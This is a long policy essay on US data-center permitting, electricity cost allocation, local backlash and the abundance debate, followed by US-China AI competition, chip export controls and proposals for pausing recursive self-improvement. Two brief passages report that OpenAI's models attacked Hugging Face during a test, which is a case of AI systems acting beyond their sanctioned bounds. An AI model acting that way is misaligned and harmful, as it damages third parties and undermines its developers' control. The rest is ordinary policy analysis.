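Data centers used about 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023. The Department of Energy projected that their share would reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, according to Edwards (2026) in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*. *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (Cohen, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection of 9.5 to 15.3 percent by 2030. If a utility builds for the top of either range and demand lands at the bottom, it will have power plants it doesn't need,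 and its customers may have to pay for them anyway.

### Where projects get stuck

A developer needs permission from a town or county to build a data center there. Congress has little control over local zoning, so federal officials have offered federal land instead. On January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The companies would pay the full cost of building and running the data centers, and would supply enough new clean power to match the data centers' use. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, although his administration also wanted data centers on federal land. Anthropic also recommended letting developers build on federal land, and thought the executive branch could arrange this without new powers from Congress.

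Environmental review can delay any project that needs a federal permit, federal land or federal money. A data center on private land may avoid a federal review, but the pipeline or transmission line that serves it often cannot. Centrist Democrats have supported firmer deadlines and better administration. Scott Peters sponsored the ePermit Act with Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, to put permitting data from across the government into one web portal. The House passed it in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Digital Permitting Bill Passes as House Preps for More Action* (2025). The bill would let officials and applicants see where a project had stalled, which would increase state capacity without weakening any environmental standard.

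Connecting to the grid takes more time because a utility or regional grid operator has to study whether existing lines can carry the extra load and what upgrades they would need. The Federation of American Scientists puts the wait for a connection to clean energy at more than two years. Grid operators often handle requests in the order they arrive, which rewards developers who file early, even if their projects are doubtful. Heatmap reports that under the permitting law Congress passed in 2026, states and utilities could instead auction spare grid capacity to data centers and use the savings to cut other customers' bills.

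Transmission is often the hardest part. A line that carries wind power across three states generally needs approval in each, and residents of the middle state may get the towers without the power. Democrats who worry about the climate have wanted federal help with these lines for years, and Republicans have wanted faster approval for pipelines, so the two parties had something to trade.

### The permitting bills of 2025 and 2026

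The House first tried a narrower bill, the SPEED Act, from Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat. It would have limited the scope of the National Environmental Policy Act and set deadlines for decisions. The bill left the dispute over transmission to the Senate, according to Latitude Media's *House passes SPEED Act, a first step toward broader permitting reform*. The House passed it on December 18, 2025, by 221 votes to 196, with only 11 Democrats in favor, according to Axios' *House passes permitting bill, but Senate plans big changes* (2025).

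More Democrats might have voted for the SPEED Act if conservative Republicans had not added an amendment that denied its benefits to offshore wind. The bill lost much of its Democratic support because of the change, according to *Trump's Energy Agenda Has Taken Over Congress' Permitting Reform Ambitions* (2025), an article that Representative Scott Peters's office republished. Clean-energy groups also withdrew their support, according to Inside Climate News' *SPEED Act Passes in House Despite Changes That Threaten Clean Power Projects*. Democrats also worried that Trump could revoke permits for wind and solar projects after agencies had issued them, and developers who expected that would gain little from faster permitting.

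On September 30, 2026, four senators unveiled a much larger bill, the nearly 500-page Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA (Treisman, 2026, *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*). They were Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island and Republicans Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah. The bill would set clearer timelines for reviews, limit lawsuits against projects, and make it easier to build interstate transmission, nuclear plants, and some oil and gas infrastructure. It would also require federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they require.

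The Senate voted 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance the bill (Henderson, 2026, *Senate Advances Permitting Reform Bill In 73 To 25 Vote*) and passed it 62 to 33 on November 19. Fifteen Democrats voted for final passage, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (MPR News, 2026) reports that Oregon Democrats Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden had delayed that vote while they pushed for amendments, including one to ban data centers on public land. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada supports permitting reform but voted no because she thought the bill's changes to historic-preservation law threatened tribal sovereignty.

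Merkley, Wyden and several other Democrats wanted to wait until January, when the party would have more power in Congress. The bill's supporters thought they could not get a better deal under a Republican president, as DiGangi (2026) explains in *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist*. Waiting would have let Democrats write the first draft, but they would still have needed Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. To win stronger protections, they would probably have had to give up something else or wait until 2029.

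The House approved the Senate's bill on December 1 by 249 to 176. Forty-six Democrats voted for it, 165 voted against it and three were absent, according to the roll call in Incumbent's *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)* (2026). The 46 defied their own leaders and the NAACP, a major civil rights group, according to Williams's *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats* (2026). Trump signed the bill on December 3. Unions and the clean-energy industry were on one side and environmental and tribal groups on the other, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026).

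Tech-district Democrats split on the bill, and so did centrists. Peters, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer supported it, as did Sam Liccardo, who succeeded Anna Eshoo in Silicon Valley. Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Suhas Subramanyam, whose district includes Loudoun County, did not. Only 46 Democrats supported the bill, and the New Democrat Coalition had more than 100 members, so most of the coalition did not vote for the largest permitting reform in decades. Many abundance writers oppose veto points, but House Democrats also have to justify pipelines to their constituents.

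Thompson's prediction came partly true. Demand from data centers helped persuade Congress to speed up permits, which will benefit both transmission lines and gas. BAAJA also narrows the states' powers under the Clean Water Act, which New York has used to stop gas pipelines. Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) describes the 46 Democrats as helping Republicans pass a law that climate, public health and tribal rights advocates widely opposed. Whether emissions end up higher depends on how many new lines developers build and whether wind and solar projects get to use them.

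### How a data center can lower or raise other people's bills

Cost allocation rules determine which electricity customers pay for new power plants and lines. Many of a utility's costs, such as poles, wires and plants, are fixed however much power customers use, so the utility spreads them over all the power it sells.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. Its customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs, or $1,000 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. A data center then opens and buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The data center pays separately for the fuel used to generate its power, but its effect on the household's bill depends on whether the utility has to build anything to serve it and how the utility divides the cost.

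| Illustrative case | Total fixed costs per year | Data center pays | Household pays per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1 billion | Nothing | $1,000 |
| No new capacity; everyone pays the same rate | $1 billion | $167 million | $833 |
| New capacity costs $500 million a year; everyone pays the same rate | $1.5 billion | $250 million | $1,250 |
| Same new capacity; data center pays 38 percent of its cost and nothing else | $1.5 billion | $190 million | $1,310 |
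| Same new capacity; data center pays its full cost | $1.5 billion | $500 million | $1,000 |
| Same new capacity; data center pays its full cost and $100 million toward the old system | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $900 |

If the utility has capacity to spare, the household saves $167 because the data center pays part of the existing costs. If the utility needs new capacity and charges everyone the same rate, the household pays $250 more. The data center would then pay $250 million toward a system whose costs it had raised by $500 million. Other customers save money only when the data center pays more toward fixed costs than it adds to them.

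This arithmetic assumes that the data center stays. A gas plant may take thirty years to pay off, while an AI company might sign a contract for ten or go out of business sooner. If the data center closes, the other customers have to pay the remaining cost of the plant. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring long contracts, minimum payments or a large exit fee.

The arithmetic also leaves out the market price of power. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power plants promise to be available in a future year. The most expensive plant that PJM needs sets the price for nearly all of them. If data centers raise demand faster than developers can build plants, owners of old plants earn more for the same service, and households pay part of the increase. A data center could cover the full cost of its own connection and still raise household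 bills in this way. Fair cost allocation therefore cannot keep bills down by itself where supply is short, which is the best consumer argument for faster permits and grid connections.

### Have data centers raised bills so far?

Cornell researchers estimate that data-center operators pay only about 38 percent of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth, according to Gioino. She also cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity prices near some data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. That increase is from the worst-affected places, and wholesale power is only one part of a household bill.

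The utility-owned research group EPRI reached a more favorable result, associating data-center growth with retail rates that were 6 percent lower on average between 2019 and 2024, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. EPRI explained that data centers shared the fixed costs of the grid and that new power plants tended to cost less than the old ones they replaced.

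*Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3, describes growing demand as only one of many influences on rates. It says that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reached similar results, except in PJM. That grid region includes northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. The review also says that Georgia Tech researchers found a small average increase in a subset of counties after their first data center arrived.

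These findings can mostly be reconciled. EPRI measured average rates over years when many utilities had room for new customers, as in the example where the household saves $167. The Cornell estimate concerns who pays for expansion. A utility can move from the first case to the second within a few years if it uses up its spare capacity. Ted Kury, an energy economist at the University of Florida, expects the full effect on prices to take years to appear. In *It may be almost impossible to make data centers pay* (Kury, 2026), he also warns that nobody has settled how to calculate a fair share of the costs.

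Comparing towns with and without data centers also doesn't establish how data centers affect electricity rates. Developers tend to choose places with spare grid capacity and relatively cheap electricity, as the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) points out, so rates near data centers may have been low before the data centers were built.

Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) cites a study that concluded Virginia customers could pay $150 to $450 more a year by 2040 if companies build the data centers they have planned and regulators don't change the current rate structure.

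Amazon says it already pays more than its share. In a study for the company, E3 estimated that a typical 100-megawatt Amazon site produced a $3.4 million surplus for the utility in 2025 in some utility territories. If a utility with a million customers passed all of that on, each would save $3.40 a year. The study is evidence that a data center can cover the cost of serving it under the right rates, but Amazon chose to publicize the result, and other companies may have negotiated different terms.

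*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) treats those negotiations as a large part of the problem. Utilities earn profits by building infrastructure, so they have a reason to attract data centers with low rates, which they can offer through special contracts. According to the Salata Institute's *How you subsidize Big Tech with your electricity bill*, consumer advocates and other customers challenge a utility's figures in an ordinary rate case, but few outsiders take part when regulators consider a special contract, and the parties often keep its terms secret. Costs can also shift because federal regulators divide the cost of interstate transmission through one process and states charge customers for it through another.

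### Making data centers pay

In 2026 Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have required states only to consider standards for dividing data-center costs. Schumer called it "toothless" (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). Democrats preferred the GRID Savings Act, which would make data centers that need at least 150 megawatts cover their own grid costs. A separate bipartisan bill, the GRID Act, would keep new sites that need 20 megawatts or more off the grid. That would protect other customers from paying for grid upgrades, but it would also encourage companies to burn gas on site.

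BAAJA made payment mandatory for data centers. Heinrich's office says they could contribute about $55 billion toward transmission over the next decade, roughly $35 billion more than under the previous policy. That extra $35 billion is about $27 a year for each of the roughly 130 million American households. This is welcome but small compared with the increases forecast for Virginia. The law also requires data centers to report their energy use to the federal government, which should make it easier to judge later disputes about fair shares.

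Mark Warner of Virginia, a former technology investor and one of the most business-friendly Senate Democrats, wants to use the tax code. Businesses normally deduct the cost of equipment over several years, but bonus depreciation lets them deduct all of it at once. A company that buys $1 billion of computers and pays tax at 21 percent would save $210 million in the first year, instead of saving the same total over five years at $42 million a year.

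One of Senator Warner's bills would let AI data centers keep bonus depreciation only if they earned one of the two highest ratings from LEED, a certification program for green buildings. Operators would also have to report their energy and water use to the states, and developers would have to submit estimates at least 180 days before opening. A second bill would deny bonus depreciation for the contents of AI data centers for five years and put the revenue into a fund for training and supporting workers. *A Framework for America's AI Future*, published by Warner's office, says the fund is not meant to slow innovation or discourage companies from adopting AI.

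The disclosure rules are sensible, since a county cannot bargain well without knowing how much water a project will use. The LEED condition is the sort of extra requirement that Ezra Klein complains about, but it gives no one the power to block a project, because a company could skip the certificate and still build. The worker fund would pay for retraining partly with tax that Congress would have collected later anyway. Taking away an immediate deduction brings in more tax now but less later, because the company can still claim the remaining deductions in future years.

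### The backlash

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear plant. Earlier polling by Politico and Public First, reported by The New Republic, found 37 percent in favor of data centers and 28 percent against. The questions differed, since Gallup asked about a data center nearby, and many people are more favorable to projects located elsewhere, a pattern familiar to housing advocates.

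In November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the industry on 40. Towns where residents had organized were more likely to have a measure on the ballot, so the average town is probably less hostile than these results suggest. Newsweek found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster data-center development were the most likely to lose. Republicans lost for many other reasons, so this does not prove that support for data centers caused the defeats. Still, candidates in both parties will have noticed these results. Sherrod Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers."

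Governors began responding before the election. Kathy Hochul froze New York permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, stopped new grid connections until the state completed an audit. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting construction of new AI data centers, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supported a moratorium. Khanna proposed a Data Center Bill of Rights instead. The Democratic governors of Virginia and New Jersey announced stricter accountability rules that would let development continue.

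A one-year freeze can be useful if officials spend the year setting rates and writing pollution rules, since a bad contract may bind customers for decades. If the year ends without new rules, New York will have delayed the projects without changing their terms. Some developers will build elsewhere, which would spare New Yorkers the noise and the demand on their local grid, but it would do little for the climate and would not help residents of a state with weaker rules.

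### Do data centers disprove the abundance argument?

The New Republic argues that the data center boom contradicts the abundance movement's central claim. Abundance writers say the country cannot build because it has too many veto points, yet corporations have built data centers quickly. Residents who stop one rely on public meetings, air-quality rules and lawsuits, the same procedures abundance writers blame for blocking homes. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI began operating a data center without going through the permitting process, and polluted the air of a community that already had too much pollution. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, so some city council members did not know what the company was doing. The magazine also cites reporting that data centers are bidding up the price of land that builders could use for housing.

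The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues in *Too Big to Fail* that the abundance agenda gives large AI companies a convenient way to justify their growing energy needs.

Abundance liberals have a good answer to the claim that the country can build. The data center boom shows that it can when the builder is extremely rich. A company that expects billions of dollars from a data center can afford lawyers, delays and several backup sites, but a nonprofit that wants to build 40 apartments cannot, so the same number of veto points may stop it. Jerusalem Demsas made a similar point when she said data centers needed no movement like the one for housing. Data centers also depend on transmission, which is still slow to build, and that is partly why companies install gas turbines beside them.

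The complaint about procedures is harder to answer. An abundance liberal who calls a public hearing obstruction when neighbors oppose apartments cannot consistently call it democracy when they oppose a data center. But many of their critics are inconsistent too. A rule that lets residents block a data center in court may also let them block a solar farm, and people who defend the rule should accept both results.

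Thompson's preference for by-right approval suggests a consistent policy for data centers. A county could publish limits on noise, water use and air pollution, require the operator to cover its grid costs, and approve any project that complied. xAI's project in Memphis would not have qualified. Air-pollution limits are much more like a building code than a hearing about parking, and Thompson wants government to deal with pollution. This approach still depends on state capacity, because the county would need inspectors who can measure emissions and officials who are free to discuss the project in public.

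Some residents may still object to a data center that obeys every rule, because they think AI will take their jobs or because they dislike the owners. A new apartment building at least gives people a place to live in the neighborhood, while a data center brings few permanent jobs and its customers may be anywhere. A county's refusal may therefore be reasonable, unless the operator offers enough in taxes or lower bills.

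Some people in the movement would rather stay out of the argument. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 Abundance conference, recalled that when asked about the movement's position on AI, he answered, "We want nothing to do with that." Inclusive Abundance, however, lists AI among its five core policy areas and calls for collaboration to meet the industry's energy needs. The movement will find it hard to distance itself from data centers while citing their demand for power as a reason to change the law.

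### Supporting data centers without opposing safety rules

A politician can want more computing capacity and still want strict rules for the models that run on it. Biden's order on data centers also called for evaluating the national-security risks of models that companies developed on federal sites. The booklet with Warner's tax proposals supports mandatory testing of frontier models before release, led by the National Security Agency. Trahan and Peters voted for BAAJA four months after introducing the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend a dangerous model. Greg Casar is skeptical of both data centers and the most advanced models. He voted against BAAJA and wants to ban superintelligence, though the two positions need separate arguments.

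Some Democrats treat a construction freeze as a way to slow AI. After the midterms, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development in a debate that was largely about data centers. A ban on new data centers would eventually leave less computing for frontier research, but it would also hold back computing for hospitals and scientists, and companies would keep the data centers they already have. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test on existing computers, and neither a construction moratorium nor cheap electricity would have prevented that.

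## Does competition with China argue for lighter rules or stricter ones?

People on every side of the AI safety debate cite China. Some fear that rules would slow American companies and let Chinese ones overtake them. Others want export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) to keep advanced AI chips out of China and preserve a lead that leaves time for safety work. A growing number of Democrats think some dangers require an agreement with Beijing, whichever country is ahead. Ro Khanna, the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, draws on all three views.

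### Would safety rules help China?

Scott Bessent, Treasury secretary in a Republican administration, warned on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Democrats on the China committee usually accept that the United States must stay ahead, but they don't conclude that Congress should leave companies alone. At a June 2025 hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead," committee members from both parties were adamant that America, not an authoritarian power, should lead, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's top Democrat, also warned about AI escaping human control. One account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Congress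 Asks Better Questions* called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever held.

Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, used the hearing to introduce the No Adversarial AI Act. MeriTalk reports that the bill would keep federal agencies from using models from companies such as China's DeepSeek without special approval. Because it would restrict Chinese products without putting any new duty on American developers, the bill is an easy way for pro-innovation Democrats to be tough on China.

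Khanna came closest to making the race argument on December 3, 2026, when he called losing to China "an economic and national security nightmare." He said Congress could not regulate or tax AI if Chinese models became the default, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026). That claim is too strong, since Congress can regulate foreign products sold in the United States and has already forced Huawei equipment out of American phone networks. His point is stronger for open-weight models, because Americans can download them without buying them from anyone.

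Competition with China counts against a safety rule only if the rule uses up a meaningful part of the American lead while Chinese companies keep advancing, and losing that part of the lead does more harm than the rule prevents. The size of the lead therefore matters a great deal.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores on a range of benchmarks to estimate that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). The research group Epoch AI found a gap about twice as large in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

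The estimates measure different abilities, so both can be right. Raschka's figure is probably more relevant to a politician worried about office software, and Epoch's is more relevant to one worried about hacking. Neither covers unreleased models. OpenAI was testing a stronger, unreleased model in July when its models attacked Hugging Face. The gap between the laboratories may therefore be wider than the gap between their products, unless Chinese companies are also holding back models.

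China's progress also seems to depend partly on America's. A joint report by Republican chairmen, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that much of China's progress relied on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers in bulk and trains its own model to imitate them. The report also found that American firms were helping supply training data, and that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

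The chairmen wanted to protect American technology, but their finding also weakens the case against safety rules. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, delaying an American release also delays their chance to copy it, while a careless release gives them new material right away.

### What a 14-day hold would cost

According to Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a similar legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Suppose Congress imposed a 14-day hold on every leading American company and China imposed none.

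If a hold delays the next American model by the full 14 days, the three-month lead shrinks by 15 percent, from about 91 days to 77. If six successive models are each delayed that long, the companies lose 84 days, or 92 percent of the lead, and finish one week ahead. This calculation assumes that the lead would otherwise have stayed at three months, that no useful work happens during a hold, and that China's pace does not change.

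The last two assumptions are doubtful. Researchers would keep working with the previous model during the two-week hold, so they would lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model would have made research 25 percent faster, 14 days of work with the old model equals 11.2 days with the new one, and the hold delays research by 2.8 days.

| Illustrative assumption | Lead lost to one hold | Lead lost to six holds | Lead left from 91 days |
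|---|---|---|---|
| Work stops during each hold; China's pace does not change | 14 days | 84 days | 7 days |
| Work stops; China slows by half as much because it copies American models | 7 days | 42 days | 49 days |
| Work continues with the old model; the new one would have been 25 percent faster; China's pace does not change | 2.8 days | 17 days | 74 days |

Holding back a more dangerous model would lose more time. A new model that doubled the speed of research would make each hold lose seven days instead of 2.8, but it would also be the kind of model that RSI's critics most want to examine. China could also speed up, perhaps by buying better chips, in which case even a short hold might be a serious setback.

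In cybersecurity, even on the harshest assumption, the same six holds would use 84 days of a lead of roughly 180 to 210 days, leaving more than three months. A legislator who cares most about hacking can therefore be more cautious than one who looks only at general benchmarks, although Epoch's gap could narrow too.

A single short hold would do little harm to the US position under any of these assumptions. Opponents who say it would let China win the race need to explain why two weeks would matter so much. Repeated holds are harder to defend, and their supporters should be prepared to address the possibility that China does not slow down.

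### The record on chip controls

President Biden's administration first restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded by designing weaker chips that complied. Donald Trump's administration blocked one of them, the H20, in April 2025, then reversed the decision that summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue.

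Centrist Democrats have mostly wanted tighter controls than Trump does. They have often worked with Republicans, and several bills from 2025 show how.

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Elizabeth Warren, a populist, sponsored it with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The Senate included it in its defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December.

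Chris Coons, a centrist Delaware Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. For 30 months, it would have blocked sales of chips better than those already allowed, and the president could not have approved them.

The Chip Security Act, whose House sponsors included New Democrats Bill Foster of Illinois and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, addresses chip smuggling. It would require companies to verify where exported chips are and report any that buyers divert, according to a transcript from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). One proposed method is for a trusted server to send the chip a coded request and time the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location,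 because network traffic may have delayed it.

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed the AI Overwatch Act after Trump's H200 decision. The bill would let Congress review and block chip sales, much as it can arms sales. His committee approved it in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, so nearly all of its Democrats were in favor.

A week before the vote, the committee heard from Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and Jon Finer, who had a similar job under Biden. According to Citizen Portal, which summarizes public meetings, they agreed that smuggling cases showed how hard enforcement was and that Congress should write backstops into law. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), testimony from a hawkish think tank, warned that "myths" were leading policymakers down a losing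 path. Members of both parties also worried that allies would relax their own restrictions if Washington did.

The Senate moved more slowly. On June 11, Warren and other members of the Senate Banking Committee called for a committee vote on a bipartisan bill to keep advanced chips out of China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Senators at the AI hearing also discussed tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, and New Kerala's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026) describes rare agreement between the parties.

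Nvidia's sales were still in dispute after the midterms. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefed two House committees behind closed doors on December 1 and was due to appear publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later, Parekh reported. Huang and Amodei had disagreed about China and open-source AI all year. Huang has long argued that export controls push Chinese customers toward domestic suppliers and give companies like Huawei the money to catch up. This objection is serious because Washington loses influence over China's AI companies if they stop needing American chips.

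But a member of Congress who accepts it should be careful about also opposing safety rules because of China. Nvidia's chip sales to Chinese laboratories could reduce the American lead by much more than a two-week hold would. Warren and Coons are at least consistent, since they would protect the lead by restricting what Chinese developers can buy.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Lawmakers usually defend chip controls by talking about China's military and American jobs. The safety argument for the controls is that American companies with a comfortable lead can stop to test a dangerous model without losing first place, while companies that are barely ahead will be more afraid to stop.

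Chip controls help only if someone uses the lead they create to work on safety. A company that uses three extra months to build a stronger model has not made the public safer, and competition from domestic rivals may force it to use the time that way. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would race one another even if China had no AI industry. Chip controls therefore need to be paired with a domestic rule, or a reliable agreement among the companies, to provide the promised time for safety work.

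Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, thinks the time would be too short anyway. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he said that plans for American companies to race ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to work out how to make AI safe, which might take far longer. Judging by Raschka's estimate, a couple of months looks about right. A three-month lead can still be useful to someone who expects the remaining problems to take a few weeks of testing, but is of little use to someone who thinks researchers need ten years.

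It is unclear how well the chip controls have worked. Four years after the first controls, the gap is only three months, though it might have been smaller without them. Smuggling and distillation both let Chinese developers get around a shortage of chips. Jared Kaplan found that better methods drove recent progress more than extra computing did, which is another reason to doubt that chip controls alone can keep China far behind.

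### Dangers that neither country can manage alone

Ten days after Coxon resigned, 29 House Democrats asked the Trump administration to open a lasting dialogue with China on AI safety. Gregory Meeks of New York and Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs of California led the September 18 letter, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). They wanted shared safety standards and "red lines," a permanent crisis channel, cooperation to keep advanced AI from spreading to third parties, and talks between researchers.

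The letter argued that people can misuse a model far from where a company trained it, and that both countries are vulnerable to engineered diseases and attacks on infrastructure. It also said that the two governments had "no reliable means to inform one another" of AI risks.

Its signers span much of the party. They include Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence; Brad Schneider of Illinois, who chairs the New Democrat Coalition; and Jim Costa of California, who belongs to the Blue Dogs. Bera was one of the eight members who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Two of the others, Lofgren and Eshoo, had argued that only the federal government could negotiate AI rules with foreign countries, which Bera was now asking it to do.

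The Center for American Progress had made a similar proposal four days earlier. It said the administration had an obligation to explore slowing automated AI development with China, and it listed five goals for the talks, including an "AI red phone" and a shared definition of an urgent safety concern. It acknowledged that nobody knew how either government would respond. Bessent had already rejected a pause because he said China would not join one, but that is a reason to ask China whether it would.

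James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said on November 5 that the Chinese Communist Party did not want rogue AI agents attacking its water authorities either (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). He is probably right, since a government that tries to control its citizens' speech has good reason to dislike software that nobody controls. But China's leaders can share the fear and still think that their own companies are careful enough, or that the warnings are an American trick to slow those companies down.

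Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a week after the House letter. Their summit ended on September 25 with a two-month extension of their trade truce, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). Yang's comparison of AI risk to a pathogen fits the letter well, since an outbreak can harm a country however strong its army is.

### Khanna on the China committee

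Khanna had succeeded Krishnamoorthi as the committee's top Democrat by spring 2026, and at first he pursued familiar complaints. He questioned witnesses about distillation at an April 16 hearing on how China was acquiring frontier AI despite export controls, according to the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses During Hearing* (2026). In May he and his colleagues asked Trump to protect national security and put American workers first at his meeting with Xi in Beijing.

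In August Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the government's ability to test Chinese models (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in those models. His complaint was about state capacity, and any abundance liberal could agree with it.

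Coxon's resignation and Xi's visit then led Khanna to broaden his subject. As the minority, the committee's Democrats could not call official hearings or compel testimony, so Khanna used shadow hearings, which are unofficial sessions with invited witnesses. He held one on human rights in China with Jim McGovern of Massachusetts on September 15. In a speech in New York on September 21, he combined safeguards against losing control of AI with economic competition and military deterrence.

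Two days later he held a virtual hearing on a US-China agreement to pace AI development. The committee's Democrats called the hearing the first of its kind in Congress, and all eleven asked Trump that day to make AI a central topic of his meeting with Xi (Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

Khanna also wrote to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. He first asked them to join American laboratories in committing to slow frontier AI development until safeguards caught up. They did not answer by his September 22 deadline. A week later he asked whether they were building self-improving systems, when they expected to reach AGI, how they tested models before release, and whether they would install kill switches and accept independent inspections. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) quotes his warning that neither country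 wins "if humans lose control of this technology."

The letters were unlikely to get useful answers, because they also accused the companies of censorship, involvement in human rights abuses, support for China's military and illegal copying of American models. A Chinese executive would also probably need his government's approval before promising an American congressman anything about inspections. Khanna sensibly concluded from the companies' silence that governments would have to make the agreement, but Bessent could take it as evidence that China will not slow down.

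In the same week, Khanna asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for one assessment of how well the United States could respond if people lost control of an advanced system, and another of what Xi and the Communist Party understand about catastrophic risks. The second would be especially useful, because an American negotiator needs to know whether Beijing's concern is genuine. Khanna also wanted intelligence agencies to get better at monitoring Chinese laboratories. His domestic bill would have the administration seek enforceable agreements and targeted export controls (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

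On October 1, Khanna (2026) presented the proposal to a conservative audience in *US and China can't afford an AI arms race*, a Fox News opinion article. The article proposed a treaty with five pillars, including a global pause on superintelligence.

His December 3 shadow hearing had three witnesses. Malo Bourgon runs MIRI and advocates halting superintelligence. Ben Angel Chang is the founding chief executive of the Center for American Continuity. Janet Egan directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, an abundance-friendly think tank that favors an "all of the above" energy strategy for data centers. Two years earlier, it would have been surprising to see Bourgon and Egan at the same hearing.

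Khanna told them that "whether we win or we lose," the risks of AI "could not be greater." If China won, he expected its surveillance state to become the global norm and feared that Americans would be unable to stop cyberattacks on their infrastructure. If America won carelessly, he expected millions of people to lose their livelihoods and thought terrorists might be able to develop biological weapons. He wanted America to compete "with common sense."

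He then repeated five principles for a treaty:

- a global pause on RSI
- a global pause on AGI
- mandatory kill switches
- mandatory auditing
- robust verification that Beijing is following the rules

Khanna defined AGI as AI that exceeds human capabilities, which is closer to what most people in the field call superintelligence. A treaty would have to specify which meaning it uses, because a ban on systems that merely match people at most intellectual work would apply much sooner, and perhaps to models companies already have.

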